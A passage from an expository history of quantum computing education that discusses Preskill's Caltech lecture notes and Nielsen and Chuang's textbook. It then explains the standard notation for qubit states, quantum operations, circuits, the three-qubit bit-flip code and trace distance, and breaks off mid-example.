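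The most dated part of the first chapter is its survey of hardware. It covers trapped ions, atoms in optical cavities (Kimble's approach) and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses the nuclei of molecules in a liquid as qubits. Preskill wrote that NMR had just taken the lead, but warned that it would struggle to get much past ten qubits. The survey omits superconducting circuits, which by 2021 he was calling one of the two most advanced technologies, along with trapped ions. The chapter's arguments are still sound, but a beginner can't easily tell which pages are out of date.

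The largest gap is Chapter 8, on fault tolerance. Preskill has taught the subject repeatedly, including in four lectures in early 2016. *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation* (Preskill, 2015), the page for that class, provides handwritten notes and lists reviews of error correction by Daniel Gottesman and Barbara Terhal. Gottesman was Preskill's student, and Gottesman's 1997 thesis is still a standard reference on the subject. A determined reader can therefore learn fault tolerance from the course's web pages and other people's writing, but without the connected explanation that the typeset chapters offer.

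Handwritten notes also let Preskill teach research that is too new for any textbook. In spring 2026 he used the revised Chapter 7 for the first four lectures, on topics such as the limits on codes whose checks involve only neighbouring qubits. The other 14 covered newer codes without this restriction and ways to compute with them. In *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation*, Preskill (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has typeset his handwritten notes for those 14 lectures, and adds, "I have not checked these." Typesetting had been the obstacle for years, and an AI system can now do it quickly. Checking still requires an expert, and readers are less likely to suspect a wrong sign in clean print than in handwriting.

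Mistakes were a risk in the 1990s too, since Preskill published his notes as fast as he lectured. A copy of the first chapter on a Hungarian website reverses the two outcomes of Deutsch's problem. The site's copy of the second chapter describes a product of unitary operators as "finite" instead of "unitary". Anyone who follows the algebra will notice these errors, but a beginner may lose an hour to them. Preskill can correct his own files at any time, whereas a publisher has to wait for a new printing, but his corrections do not reach the copies on other people's servers.

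Revision also makes the notes harder to cite. In 2000, "Preskill, Chapter 5" meant the chapter on information theory, but Chapter 5 now covers circuits. Preskill reduces the confusion by keeping the older versions on the course page. A printed edition avoids the problem because every copy has the same text and page numbers. Preskill has never presented his notes as a replacement for a printed textbook, and has listed Nielsen and Chuang's alongside them since at least 2005.

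For someone studying alone, the notes came with more support than most textbooks offer, although nobody marks their homework. In 2005–06 Preskill posted seven problem sets with full solutions, and in 2020 he recorded the lectures on Chapters 1 to 6 and put them on YouTube. He did not record the spring 2024 class on quantum Shannon theory (Preskill, 2024, *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation*) or the 2026 class, so outsiders have to learn the newer material from the written notes.

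### Use outside Caltech

Teachers elsewhere soon adapted the notes. Peng's *Quantum Computation Lecture Notes* (2003), posted on the website of National Taiwan University's computer science department, credits Preskill's 1998 notes as its basis. It begins with the same axioms and repeats Preskill's wording in its definition of a state, but adds that a state is a column of n numbers, which would help a reader who knew matrices but no physics. In San Diego, McGreevy's *Physics 130C Lecture Notes, Winter 2015* (2015) names Preskill's notes first among the sources for a course on quantum mechanics, so the notes were also used in ordinary physics teaching. *Physics 219* (2005), an entry in ComPADRE's catalogue of physics teaching resources, lists the course page as free to use.

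When Scott Aaronson posted notes from his undergraduate course in August 2018, he left notes above undergraduate level, such as "Preskill's legendary notes", out of his comparison. His course, described in *Lecture notes! Intro to Quantum Information Science*, required only some linear algebra and some knowledge of algorithms, and it introduced quantum gates in the fourth lecture. One reader objected that Aaronson had forgotten the notes of John Watrous, a computer scientist at Waterloo, with which the reader had started learning quantum computing. Aaronson added them, and Preskill also recommends them to his own students.

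These examples show that people in different countries and departments used Preskill's notes, and that experts regarded them as a standard reference. Finding out what share of newcomers used them would take a survey or a large collection of syllabuses. Preskill's notes were never the only free ones, so a computer scientist could start with Watrous or Aaronson and turn to Preskill later for the physics.

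## The Nielsen and Chuang textbook

In 1998, a computer scientist reading Preskill's notes had to read about rotating electrons before reaching a second qubit. By then, Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang were writing a textbook for people trained in one of the field's disciplines who knew little of the others. Cambridge University Press published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* in 2000, and researchers came to call it "Mike and Ike", after an American sweet.

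### Writing the book

Nielsen had learned the subject from photocopied papers and, like Shor, entered the field because he happened to be near people who knew what to read. In an oral history interview, Zierler's *Michael Nielsen* (2022), he recalls that in 1992, as an 18-year-old at the University of Queensland, he asked his quantum mechanics lecturer, Gerard Milburn, for extra reading. Milburn gave him 500 to 1,000 pages of papers, including Deutsch's and Feynman's on quantum computing, and told him that the subject was going to be very important. Milburn later advised him to do his doctorate with Carl Caves in New Mexico, where Benjamin Schumacher was a regular visitor.

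Chuang had trained in two of the disciplines, taking degrees in physics and electrical engineering at MIT and then a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, according to MIT Physics' *Isaac Chuang '90*. James (2001), in *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, a review of the book for Physics Today, credits Chuang and his coworkers with the first experimental implementation of a quantum algorithm, in 1997.

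Nielsen and Chuang got to know each other at a workshop in Santa Barbara that ran for the second half of 1996. Almost everyone in the field came through at some point, but the two of them stayed the longest, had many lunches together and started writing papers. Chuang submitted his Stanford thesis that December. Simon Capelin, an editor at Cambridge University Press, was visiting when somebody passed him the thesis, and he asked Chuang whether he wanted to turn it into a book. A day or two later, in a Borders bookstore, Chuang suggested to Nielsen that they write a textbook together. Nielsen had been toying with the idea of one for a year or two. He told Zierler that he said yes without quite realizing how much work the book would be, and it took them more than three years.

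Nielsen did part of the work on *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* as a postdoctoral fellow at Caltech, where Preskill was teaching from his own notes. In the acknowledgements, Nielsen and Chuang each name the people who most influenced how they think about the subject. Nielsen lists five physicists, including Preskill, and Chuang lists four people, including the information theorist Tom Cover and the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani. They also thank dozens of others for help with the book, including Shor, Kitaev and Gottesman, which meant that many of the people whose results they were explaining could correct them. Chuang gave a talk about the book, *On the making of Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2025), at the American Physical Society's session on *The Early History of Quantum Information Physics*.

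### Background from three disciplines

In the preface, Nielsen and Chuang say they wanted to supply the computer science, mathematics and physics that a newcomer needs, and then to develop the field's central results in detail. They assumed readers had the background of a beginning graduate student in at least one of the three subjects. When the book came out, Nielsen explained the first aim more plainly in a University of Queensland press release, *UQ researcher co-authors world-first quantum computation textbook* (2000). He said that computer scientists would find it hard to read introductions to quantum mechanics written by physicists, and that he and Chuang wanted to help people learn the field's "basic language".

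Nielsen and Chuang put the background into the three chapters of the book's first part. Chapter 1 is an overview for readers who know neither physics nor computer science. It covers qubits, gates and teleportation, and reaches Deutsch's algorithm on page 32. Preskill also used this algorithm as his first example. Chapter 2 teaches quantum mechanics and Chapter 3 teaches computer science. They expected readers to study one of these two chapters closely and skim the other, depending on their training, and to come back later to fill any gaps.

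Chapter 2 opens in a way a physicist would find odd, with 19 pages of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. It does not state the first postulate of quantum mechanics until page 80. Throughout the book, unless they note otherwise, Nielsen and Chuang assume that every vector space has a finite number of dimensions, which is enough for qubits.

David DiVincenzo, an IBM physicist who reviewed the book in the second issue of the new journal *Quantum Information and Computation*, thought the chapter was useful to physicists too. In *Book Review on Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, DiVincenzo (2001) calls the material "deceptively" elementary and gives the example of the tensor product, the rule for combining the state spaces of two systems into one. The state of one qubit is a vector with two components, so the joint state of two qubits has 2 × 2 = 4 components,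 and the joint state of three has eight. The definition of entanglement depends on this rule. DiVincenzo complained that ordinary quantum mechanics textbooks barely mention the tensor product and that readers then forget or misunderstand it. A student who has only studied a single particle moving through space has had little reason to use it.

Chapter 3 gives physicists 51 pages on computation. It describes Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and circuits, then explains how to measure a problem's difficulty and defines the classes P and NP. It also has a section on energy use in computing, the subject Preskill opened his course with. Appendices review probability, group theory, the number theory behind factoring, and the RSA cryptosystem.

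Experts disagreed about how advanced the book was. Lov Grover, who reviewed it for the *American Journal of Physics* in 2002, recalled a postdoc who dismissed it as too elementary because it did not assume that the reader knew quantum mechanics. DiVincenzo thought it was probably too advanced for undergraduates, and predicted that a usable lower-level book would need a completely different approach and probably different authors. Both reactions are reasonable, because the book starts with what a vector space is and, 500 pages later, reaches the proof of strong subadditivity, a difficult inequality about quantum entropy.

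### From the concrete to the abstract

After the background material, Nielsen and Chuang put concrete topics before abstract ones wherever possible. Part II covers quantum computation, and Part III covers quantum information, including noise, error correction and communication. They follow the same order within chapters. The chapter on error correction, for example, works through the three-qubit codes and Shor's nine-qubit code before any general theory.

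Preskill's original order was close to the reverse, with noise and information theory before computing. Nielsen and Chuang present Shor's factoring algorithm on page 232 and the general theory of noise only on page 353, so computer scientists could start with the part that resembled their own subject. The drawback is that Part II, apart from the chapter on hardware, covers idealized machines that never make mistakes, and readers learn only later how much work it takes to approximate one.

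Readers did not have to follow the printed order. The preface has a diagram of how the chapters depend on one another, and the authors suggest several courses, each with a different selection of chapters. The table lists these courses, with page counts from the 2010 edition.

| Chapter | Pages | Computation, one semester | Information, one semester | Quantum mechanics for physics students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
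| 1. Introduction and overview | 59 | parts | parts | |
| 2. Quantum mechanics | 60 | parts | parts | main focus |
| 3. Computer science | 51 | parts | parts | |
| 4. Quantum circuits | 45 | yes | | basic parts |
| 5. Quantum Fourier transform | 32 | yes | | parts |
| 6. Quantum search | 29 | yes | | parts |
| 7. Physical realization | 76 | parts | | yes |
| 8. Noise and quantum operations | 46 | yes | yes | optional |
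| 9. Distance measures | 26 | yes | yes | optional |
| 10. Quantum error correction | 75 | main focus | yes | optional |
| 11. Entropy and information | 28 | | yes | optional |
| 12. Quantum information theory | 80 | | yes | optional |

The course on quantum information skips Part II, so an engineer interested in channels and noise could leave out the algorithms. Nielsen and Chuang thought a full-year class could cover all 607 pages and still have time for extra reading. That comes to about 20 dense pages a week over 30 weeks. DiVincenzo, however, expected even the most advanced graduate course to cover only some of the material.

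The last column gives Nielsen and Chuang's most ambitious suggestion. They hoped physics departments would use the book for a first course in quantum mechanics, because they believed the usual partial differential equations often obscure the basic ideas. Few departments seem to have done this, judging by the American syllabi that Buzzell and colleagues analysed.

### Exercises and reading lists

Cambridge University Press's catalogue page for the anniversary edition, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2011), lists 598 exercises, about one for every page of the main text. Nielsen and Chuang placed them within the explanations they test and meant nearly all of them to take a few minutes. When they thought readers would believe an argument only after working through it themselves, they sometimes set it as an exercise instead of explaining it. They advised students to try every exercise,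 and said that anyone who struggled with many of them had probably missed a key concept and should go back to it. This gave people studying alone a way to check their progress.

In one of the *Endorsements* on Nielsen's website, Charles Bennett wrote that an independent student could spend "an enjoyable year" on the book and then be ready to read current papers and do serious research. At that pace, the student would do eleven or twelve exercises a week.

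The longer problems at the ends of the chapters introduce topics that Nielsen and Chuang had no room to cover, often in several linked parts that build up one line of thought. Some were unsolved when the book went to press, and these were marked "Research". DiVincenzo liked them because they would put a student "right in the thick of current activity", and joked that a future edition might have to include the solutions. Students could meet open questions in this textbook, whereas in an older subject they might need years of courses to understand one.

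Each chapter also ends with a section called "History and further reading", which explains who found what and recommends papers. Students using the preprint archive had to decide for themselves which of several thousand papers to read. These sections helped by showing them which papers Nielsen and Chuang, both active researchers, thought worth reading and how one result had led to the next.

The general reading list in the preface suggests what beginners had to work with before 2000. In it, Nielsen and Chuang recommend Preskill's lecture notes, which they call superb, and nine overviews of particular topics. Four of the overviews are doctoral theses, including Gottesman's on error correction and Nielsen's own on quantum information theory.

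### Results that appeared first in the textbook

Textbooks usually explain results already published by others, but DiVincenzo singled out two places where Nielsen and Chuang went further than the existing literature.

One was the Solovay–Kitaev theorem, which concerns the number of gates a computation needs. Real hardware performs only a few kinds of gate well, but an algorithm may use any gate from a continuous range, so engineers have to approximate each one with a sequence of available gates. With a simple method, making the approximation ten times more accurate takes a sequence about ten times as long. The theorem guarantees that, for an error of at most ε on a single qubit, the length needs to grow only as a fixed power of log(1/ε), so doubling the number of correct decimal places multiplies the length by a constant.

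The difference determines whether some algorithms are worth running. If an algorithm has m gates and the total error must stay below ε, each gate may contribute an error of about ε/m. Under the simple method, each gate takes about m/ε steps, so the whole computation takes about m²/ε. Grover's search algorithm needs only about the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search needs, so squaring the number of gates would cancel its advantage. Under the theorem, the computation takes about m times a power of log(m/ε) steps, and Grover's algorithm keeps most of its advantage.

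According to DiVincenzo, Robert Solovay and Alexei Kitaev had each reported results on this problem but had not fully published them. Nielsen and Chuang gave the proof its own appendix. DiVincenzo judged their treatment the most complete and clearest available, and thought it also pointed to more efficient ways of building gates.

The other was a proof that BB84, the quantum key distribution scheme Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, is secure. Alice sends Bob a series of random bits, each as a single qubit. For each bit she chooses at random between two encodings, |0⟩ and |1⟩ or the equal superpositions |0⟩ + |1⟩ and |0⟩ − |1⟩. Bob chooses at random which encoding to measure in. Afterwards they announce their choices, but not the bits, keep the bits for which their choices matched, and compare a sample of them. An eavesdropper who intercepts every qubit, guesses the encoding and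 sends on a replacement will cause errors in about a quarter of the bits they keep.

A cleverer eavesdropper might store all the qubits and measure them together after hearing the announcements. Dominic Mayers had proved BB84 secure against every such strategy, but his proof was hard to follow. Shor and Preskill found a simpler one in 2000, building on work by Hoi-Kwong Lo and H. F. Chau. They began with an imaginary version of the scheme in which Alice and Bob share entangled pairs and use quantum error correction to remove the effects of noise and eavesdropping. A perfectly entangled pair cannot be correlated with anything else, so nobody else can know the bits that Alice and Bob get by measuring it. They then turned this scheme into BB84 step by step, showing that each change left it just as secure. The final scheme needs only ordinary error correction on the measured bits, so Alice and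 Bob don't need a quantum computer.

Nielsen and Chuang discussed the argument at length with both of its inventors, and DiVincenzo credits them with the first full explanation of it. The proof was new the year the book came out, so students could learn one of the field's major recent results from a textbook, whereas in most sciences they would have waited years.

Nielsen and Chuang thank DiVincenzo in their acknowledgements, and James worked at Los Alamos, where they had both spent time. Competent reviewers who did not know them must have been hard to find in such a small field, but these connections are a reason to give the reviewers' general praise somewhat less weight. The two claims about the proofs are more reliable because any specialist could have checked them against the literature.

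### What the authors left out

Nielsen and Chuang apologize in the preface for three omissions, and give a reason for each.

Entanglement measures are numbers that express how entangled a state is. Researchers were still working out the rules for converting one kind of entanglement into another, and Nielsen and Chuang thought the results were too incomplete for a full treatment, so they gave the subject 11 pages in the last chapter. It must have been a hard decision for Nielsen, whose own research was in this area. He told the University of Queensland that discovering entanglement as a resource was comparable to the move from the Bronze Age to the Iron Age. The 11 pages include a section on how two people can transform the entanglement they share. In his *Biographical Background*, Nielsen lists a theorem on that question first among the contributions he is proudest of.

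The second omission was quantum communication complexity, the study of how much Alice and Bob must communicate to solve a problem when each holds part of the input, and whether sending qubits helps. Nielsen and Chuang said they feared that their coverage of the subject would be obsolete before the book came out.

Nielsen and Chuang limited hardware to one chapter for lack of space, since a fuller account would have required more physics, chemistry and engineering. The chapter is still the second longest in the book, at 76 pages. It devotes 15 pages to trapped ions and 19 to nuclear magnetic resonance, but has no section on superconducting circuits, which Preskill had also omitted from his 1997 survey.

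Reviewers noted topics that the book left out. James missed decoherence-free subspaces, which are sets of states that certain kinds of noise do not affect, and continuous-variable methods, which store information in quantities such as the strength of a light field instead of in qubits. But he did not blame Nielsen and Chuang, because nobody could tell what would be popular in a few months, let alone what would last. DiVincenzo also sympathized, writing that including everything would have taken three volumes.

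DiVincenzo also noticed that Nielsen and Chuang had left out ways of computing by teleportation, including some that one of them had invented. In gate teleportation, one prepares a special entangled state in advance, then applies a gate to a qubit by teleporting it through that state. This is useful when the gate often fails, because one can keep trying to prepare the state and use it only after a success. Nielsen and Chuang had found an early version almost by accident, but they misjudged its prospects. Nielsen told Zierler that it was a side project they nearly didn't write up, and that it later became very important. Gottesman and Chuang developed it, then Milburn and two colleagues took it further, and it is now central to the work of companies such as PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer out of light.

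### How well the book aged

DiVincenzo reported that some people in 2001 doubted that a book written so early in its field's life could have lasting value. He disagreed. He expected ten more years of progress to make the field much larger and quite different, but thought it would still rest on the foundations set out in the book.

Nielsen and Chuang reviewed those ten years in a new introduction and afterword to the anniversary edition, which Cambridge published in 2010. They wrote that the theoretical foundations were still similar to those they had described, although knowledge had advanced greatly in many areas. The main ideas in quantum algorithms had hardly changed since 2000, which was disappointing for the field, though good for the book.

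Hardware had changed the most. Experimenters had run many algorithms on two or three trapped ions, and simple two-qubit algorithms on superconducting circuits. Some of the theory behind the hardware chapter had also changed. In 2000 Nielsen and Chuang had listed four things that a quantum computer must be able to do: hold quantum information, carry out gates, prepare a starting state and measure the result. Theorists then discovered that measurements can replace the gates, which Nielsen and Chuang wrote in the afterword had overturned the conventional wisdom. In this method, an experimenter prepares a large entangled state called a cluster state, which is the same for every computation, and measures its qubits one by one. The choice and order of the measurements determine the computation.

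Another surprise was that adding sources and detectors of single photons to a certain class of optical devices, made of parts such as mirrors and beam splitters, gives them the full power of a quantum computer. Theorists had long known that an ordinary computer can easily simulate these devices without the additions.

The clearest reversal concerned a conjecture on page 554 about how many ordinary bits a noisy quantum channel can carry. A sender who uses the channel many times can prepare a separate state for each use or entangle the states across several uses. Theorists had a formula for the best rate with separate states and conjectured that entanglement would not improve on it, which would have let them find any channel's capacity by studying a single use. Matthew Hastings showed that entanglement does improve the rate for some channels. Finding the capacity may therefore require considering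 longer and longer blocks of uses, and there is generally no practical way to do this.

The authors had presented the statement as an unsolved conjecture, so they had not made an error. But they left the conjecture in the main text in 2010 and corrected it only in the afterword, which a student who turns straight to Chapter 12 could easily miss. They also mention the discovery, which nobody had conjectured, that two channels, each useless for sending quantum information on its own, can sometimes send it when used together.

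Nielsen attributes the book's durability largely to timing. Most of the theory of error correction, the subject of the third-longest chapter, dates from between 1995 and 1997, just before and as he and Chuang were starting to write. He told Zierler that two years earlier it would have been "the wrong book at the wrong time". Their choice of what to omit also helped, because they gave the most space to results with finished proofs and the least to subjects that were still changing, so later work mostly added to what they had written.

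The book's role changed in the decade after its publication in 2000. In the 2010 introduction, Nielsen and Chuang say that it originally brought readers close to the research frontier, and that it now provides a basic foundation for approaching the latest papers.

### Earlier books

The book was not the first graduate textbook on quantum computation and quantum information, although the University of Queensland announced it as such. Its preface recommends two earlier books on the subject. The physicist Chris Fuchs went further than the university in his endorsement of the 2010 edition, wrongly writing that there had been no book on the subject before it.

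One of them is *Quantum Computing* by the computer scientist Jozef Gruska, which appeared in 1999. Bennett, a founder of the field, described Gruska's book in his endorsement as a text from the perspective of computer science, and thought that Nielsen and Chuang's book complemented it from the perspective of physics. He still regarded theirs as a physicists' book, although they had wanted to put the subject into everyone's language.

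The other is *Introduction to Quantum Computation and Information*, a 1998 collection of review articles edited by Hoi-Kwong Lo, Sandu Popescu and Tim Spiller. Preskill wrote its article on fault tolerance, the subject he never typeset for his own notes. Readers of a collection like this learn each topic from a specialist, but they have to adjust to a new author's style and assumptions with every article.

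James lists two more books from 1998 for working physicists, *Explorations in Quantum Computing* by Colin Williams and Scott Clearwater and *Introduction to Quantum Computers* by Gennady Berman and three colleagues. He describes both, and the Lo, Popescu and Spiller collection, as shorter and more introductory. *The Physics of Quantum Information*, edited by Dirk Bouwmeester, Artur Ekert and Anton Zeilinger, came out in 2000 and has much more about experiments. James found that none of the books on his list matched Nielsen and Chuang's in scope or depth, but he did not mention Gruska's book, the closest competitor to Nielsen and Chuang's.

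The mathematician Michael Freedman described the book more accurately in 2000, when he called it the first comprehensive study of quantum computation. It succeeded against several competitors, including at least one other full textbook, written by a single author, so being early was not enough to make a book the standard one.

### Readers and citations

James predicted in 2001 that the book would probably become a standard text for researchers. The paperback cost $47.95, a moderate price for 700 pages. Cambridge reprinted the book five times between 2002 and 2009, and by 2015 the anniversary edition was in its eighth printing. This suggests steady sales over 15 years, though printings can be of any size.

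Nielsen put the book's citation count at about 50,000 in October 2022, and Google Scholar listed more than 58,000 citations by December 2024. In his biographical note, Nielsen calls the book the most cited work in physics of the past 30 years and one of the ten most cited ever, based on Google Scholar data up to about 2015.

Researchers often cite a textbook to avoid proving a familiar fact again, so a citation does not mean that the person citing the book learned the subject from it. Endorsements of the 2010 edition from established researchers suggest that experts also used this book to look things up. Scott Aaronson wrote that the section on two ways of measuring how close quantum states are had been worth many times the price to him. DiVincenzo said that when a colleague asked him to explain an important point, he was relieved to remember that it was in the book and sent her there. David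 Wineland, a trapped-ion experimenter, called himself "mathematically-impaired" and liked being able to start at any point and grasp the basic ideas.

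## The concepts and notation that became standard

People who work on quantum information expect one another to be able to read a line such as

ρ → (1 − p)ρ + pXρX.

The bit-flip channel, ρ → (1 − p)ρ + pXρX, describes a qubit that flips with probability p. The density matrix ρ comes from statistical physics, and the flip operator X comes from the theory of electron spin. Treating noise as a map from inputs to outputs comes from communications engineering and mathematics. Students could learn all three together from Preskill's notes or from Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, in almost the same notation.

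### States

The state vector of a qubit is |ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, or simply the column of numbers (a, b). The brackets come from the physicist Paul Dirac, who called such a vector a "ket". Mermin begins his article with a computer scientist at a 1999 workshop in Chicago who had just realized that kets are "just vectors". The reversed bracket ⟨ψ| is the matching row vector, with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. A row times a column gives a number, the inner product ⟨φ|ψ⟩, and a column times a row gives a matrix, |ψ⟩⟨ψ|.

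Physicists had to replace the wave function, which assigns an amplitude to every point in space, with a short list of numbers, while computer scientists had to replace a string of bits with a list much longer than the string. Three bits in the state 101 become a column of eight numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in position five (counting from zero), because 101 is five in binary. Mermin admits that this is extravagant for ordinary bits, but three qubits can have nonzero numbers in all eight positions.

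If somebody knows only that a system is in state |ψ₁⟩ with probability p₁, |ψ₂⟩ with probability p₂ and so on, its density operator is

ρ = p₁|ψ₁⟩⟨ψ₁| + p₂|ψ₂⟩⟨ψ₂| + …

John von Neumann introduced the density matrix in the 1920s to describe the statistics of quantum systems. It replaces the list of states and probabilities, which contains details that no measurement can reveal. For example, an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ gives a matrix with ½ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. An equal mixture of (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 gives the same matrix. No measurement can distinguish the two mixtures, which is why Alice in Andromeda could not tell what Bob had done.

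The partial trace gives the density operator of one part of a larger system. To ignore system B, one sums over its basis states:

ρ_A = ⟨0|ρ_AB|0⟩ + ⟨1|ρ_AB|1⟩ + …,

where the brackets act only on B. Anyone who has studied probability has done something similar, by summing a joint distribution over the variable that doesn't matter. For the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the terms with different values for B drop out, and the remaining qubit has the same matrix as an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩.

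### Measurements and noise

In *Foundations I*, Preskill starts with the measurement rule taught in ordinary quantum mechanics courses. Each outcome n has a projection Pₙ, a matrix that keeps one component of the state and removes the rest. The outcome occurs with probability ⟨ψ|Pₙ|ψ⟩, and the new state is the component that Pₙ keeps, rescaled. Repeating the measurement immediately gives the same result.

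Many real detectors break this rule. A detector that absorbs a photon will find nothing if it looks again. A general measurement allows for this by having a matrix Mₘ for each outcome m. The outcome has probability

⟨ψ|Mₘ†Mₘ|ψ⟩

and leaves the state Mₘ|ψ⟩, rescaled. The dagger means swapping rows with columns and taking complex conjugates. The matrices Mₘ†Mₘ must add up to the identity I, the matrix that changes nothing, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the photon detector, M₀ = |0⟩⟨0| and M₁ = |0⟩⟨1|, so both outcomes leave no photon. Physics courses usually left out this general rule.

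The quantum opticians, engineers and mathematical physicists who developed it treated noise in a similar way. A quantum operation in operator-sum form turns ρ into

E₁ρE₁† + E₂ρE₂† + …,

where the matrices Eⱼ†Eⱼ again add up to I. Choosing E₁ = √(1 − p) I and E₂ = √p X gives the qubit that flips with probability p. Ordinary courses taught how an isolated system evolves, and physicists usually modelled noise with an equation for the particular apparatus. With the operator-sum form, a theorist can study a kind of noise without knowing what causes it, much as Shannon studied channels without asking whether they were made of copper wire.

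Different sets of matrices Eⱼ can describe the same operation. Suppose one experimenter tosses a coin and reverses the sign of a qubit's |1⟩ part if the coin lands heads, and another measures whether the qubit is 0 or 1 and discards the result. The two procedures have different matrices but the same effect on ρ, so nobody who examines the qubit afterwards can tell which one was used.

A rule that turns every density operator into another one may still be physically impossible. The University of Maryland's *Lecture 4* gives the example of transposition, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Transposing the density operator of a single system gives a valid density operator, but applying transposition to one half of the entangled pair above produces a matrix with an eigenvalue of −½. A density operator's eigenvalues are probabilities, so they can't be negative. Mathematicians call a rule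 completely positive if it never produces negative eigenvalues from a density operator, even when applied to only part of a system.

Researchers agree on the mathematical description of quantum processes but still use several names for it. In *Distance measures to compare real and ideal quantum processes*, Gilchrist, Langford and Nielsen prefer "quantum operation" to "completely positive map" and "superoperator". In *Quantum Channels & Generalized Measurements*, Poremba (2025) uses the engineers' word, "channel", with computer science students at Boston University.

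### Gates and circuits

The circuit diagram came from computer science. *Elementary gates for quantum computation* (Barenco, Bennett and colleagues, 1995) helped to establish it and also introduced the word "qubit" to the preprint archive. Each horizontal line, or wire, represents a qubit, and time runs from left to right. Wires cannot branch, because a branch would copy a qubit.

Before the circuit model became standard, theorists worked mainly with quantum Turing machines, in which even the position of the reading head can be in superposition. Andrew Yao proved that circuits can simulate these machines. Circuits are easier to think about because the wiring is fixed and only the data are quantum.

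The table gives the usual gates and what each does to a qubit with amplitudes (a, b).

| Gate | Circuit symbol | New amplitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Pauli X | box marked X | (b, a) |
| Pauli Y | box marked Y | (−ib, ia) |
| Pauli Z | box marked Z | (a, −b) |
| Hadamard | box marked H | ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) |
| Phase | box marked S | (a, ib) |
| π/8 | box marked T | (a, e^(iπ/4) b) |
| Controlled-NOT (two qubits) | dot on the control wire, joined by a line to ⊕ on the target wire | the amplitudes of 10 and 11 change places |

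Physicists knew X, Y and Z as σx, σy and σz, the matrices Wolfgang Pauli used for electron spin, while computer scientists would recognize X as a NOT gate. The controlled-NOT, which flips the target if the control is 1, came from research on reversible computing. The gate had no settled name in 1995. Deutsch had introduced it as the "measurement gate", and Barenco and colleagues called it XOR.

"Elementary Gates for Quantum Computation" proved that the controlled-NOT and the one-qubit gates are enough to build any operation on any number of qubits. This surprised people who knew reversible computing, because on ordinary bits the NOT and controlled-NOT can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions, and AND is not among them. The proof includes a way to build a controlled version of any one-qubit gate U. Three gates that cancel when applied in sequence are placed on the target wire, with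 a controlled-NOT in each of the two gaps. When the control is 0, the controlled-NOTs do nothing and the three gates cancel. When it is 1, the target is flipped in each gap, and the right choice of gates makes the whole sequence equal U, except perhaps for a phase factor that a fourth gate, on the control wire, can supply.

Beginners often get the order of operations wrong. A circuit runs from left to right, but in a formula the operation next to the state acts first, so applying X and then H to |0⟩ is written HX|0⟩.

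### The three-qubit code, step by step

Describing the three-qubit bit-flip code requires most of this vocabulary. Peter Shor says in MIT's *Lecture 27* that Asher Peres first investigated the code in 1985, ten years before Shor's nine-qubit code.

The encoding circuit has three wires. The top one carries a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and the other two start as |0⟩. A controlled-NOT from the first qubit to the second, and another from the first to the third, change the state as follows:

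a|000⟩ + b|100⟩ → a|000⟩ + b|110⟩ → a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

Three separate copies would also contain terms such as a²b|001⟩, so this is not cloning.

If noise flips the second qubit, the state becomes a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. Measuring all three qubits would show which one had flipped, but it would destroy the superposition, as IBM's *Repetition codes* points out.

One can find out only whether the first two qubits agree by adding a fourth qubit in the state |0⟩ and applying a controlled-NOT to it from the first qubit, then another from the second. If they agree, the extra qubit flips twice or not at all and ends as 0. If they differ, it flips once and ends as 1. In the damaged state, the first two qubits differ in both terms, 010 and 101, so the extra qubit ends as 1 in both. Measuring it therefore gives no information about a and b and leaves them unchanged. A second extra qubit does the same for qubits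 2 and 3.

| Qubit that flipped | Check on 1 and 2 | Check on 2 and 3 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | do nothing |
| first | 1 | 0 | apply X to the first |
| second | 1 | 1 | apply X to the second |
| third | 0 | 1 | apply X to the third |

A coding theorist would write the checks as the bit strings 110 and 011, with a 1 for each bit that takes part, and call the pair of results the syndrome. Preskill's chapter *Quantum Error Correction* describes the same checks as measurements of Z₁Z₂ and other products of Z operators. Z multiplies |0⟩ by +1 and |1⟩ by −1, so Z₁Z₂ is +1 when the two qubits agree and −1 when they differ. Researchers who can translate between the two notations can turn decades of results about ordinary codes into results about quantum codes.

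If each qubit flips independently with probability p, the code fails when two or three of them flip. Suppose the first two do. The state becomes a|110⟩ + b|001⟩, the checks point to the third qubit, and the "correction" produces a|111⟩ + b|000⟩, with a and b exchanged. There are three ways to choose two qubits, so the probability of failure is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.01 this is 0.000298, about 34 times better than an unprotected qubit. At p = 0.1 it is 0.028, about 3.6 times better, and the code doesn't help when p is ½ or more.

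The code cannot detect or correct sign errors. A Z on any of the three qubits gives a|000⟩ − b|111⟩, and both checks still read 0. If each qubit suffers a sign error with probability 0.01, the encoded state has the wrong sign 2.94% of the time. Shor's nine-qubit code removed this weakness. The calculation also assumes that the extra qubits and the gates work perfectly and that flips are independent. If a stray field flips neighbouring qubits together, the code will fail much more often than the formula predicts.

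### Telling two states apart

Alice sends Bob a qubit in state ρ or state σ, with even odds, and Bob guesses which. Whatever he measures, he will divide the possible outcomes into those that make him guess ρ and those that make him guess σ. If E is the matrix for guessing ρ, he is right with probability

½ + ½ tr(E(ρ − σ)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. He does best when E picks out the directions in which ρ − σ has positive eigenvalues. The sum of those eigenvalues is the trace distance,

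D(ρ, σ) = ½ tr|ρ − σ|,

where |ρ − σ| is the matrix with every eigenvalue made positive. So Bob's best chance is ½ + D/2. Richard Cleve teaches this at the University of Waterloo as the Holevo–Helstrom theorem, after a mathematician and an engineer who both worked on detecting faint signals. For ordinary probabilities, the trace distance is half the sum of the differences between two distributions, which statisticians and computer scientists already used.

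Take |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the two states in Preskill's guessing game. Their density operators are

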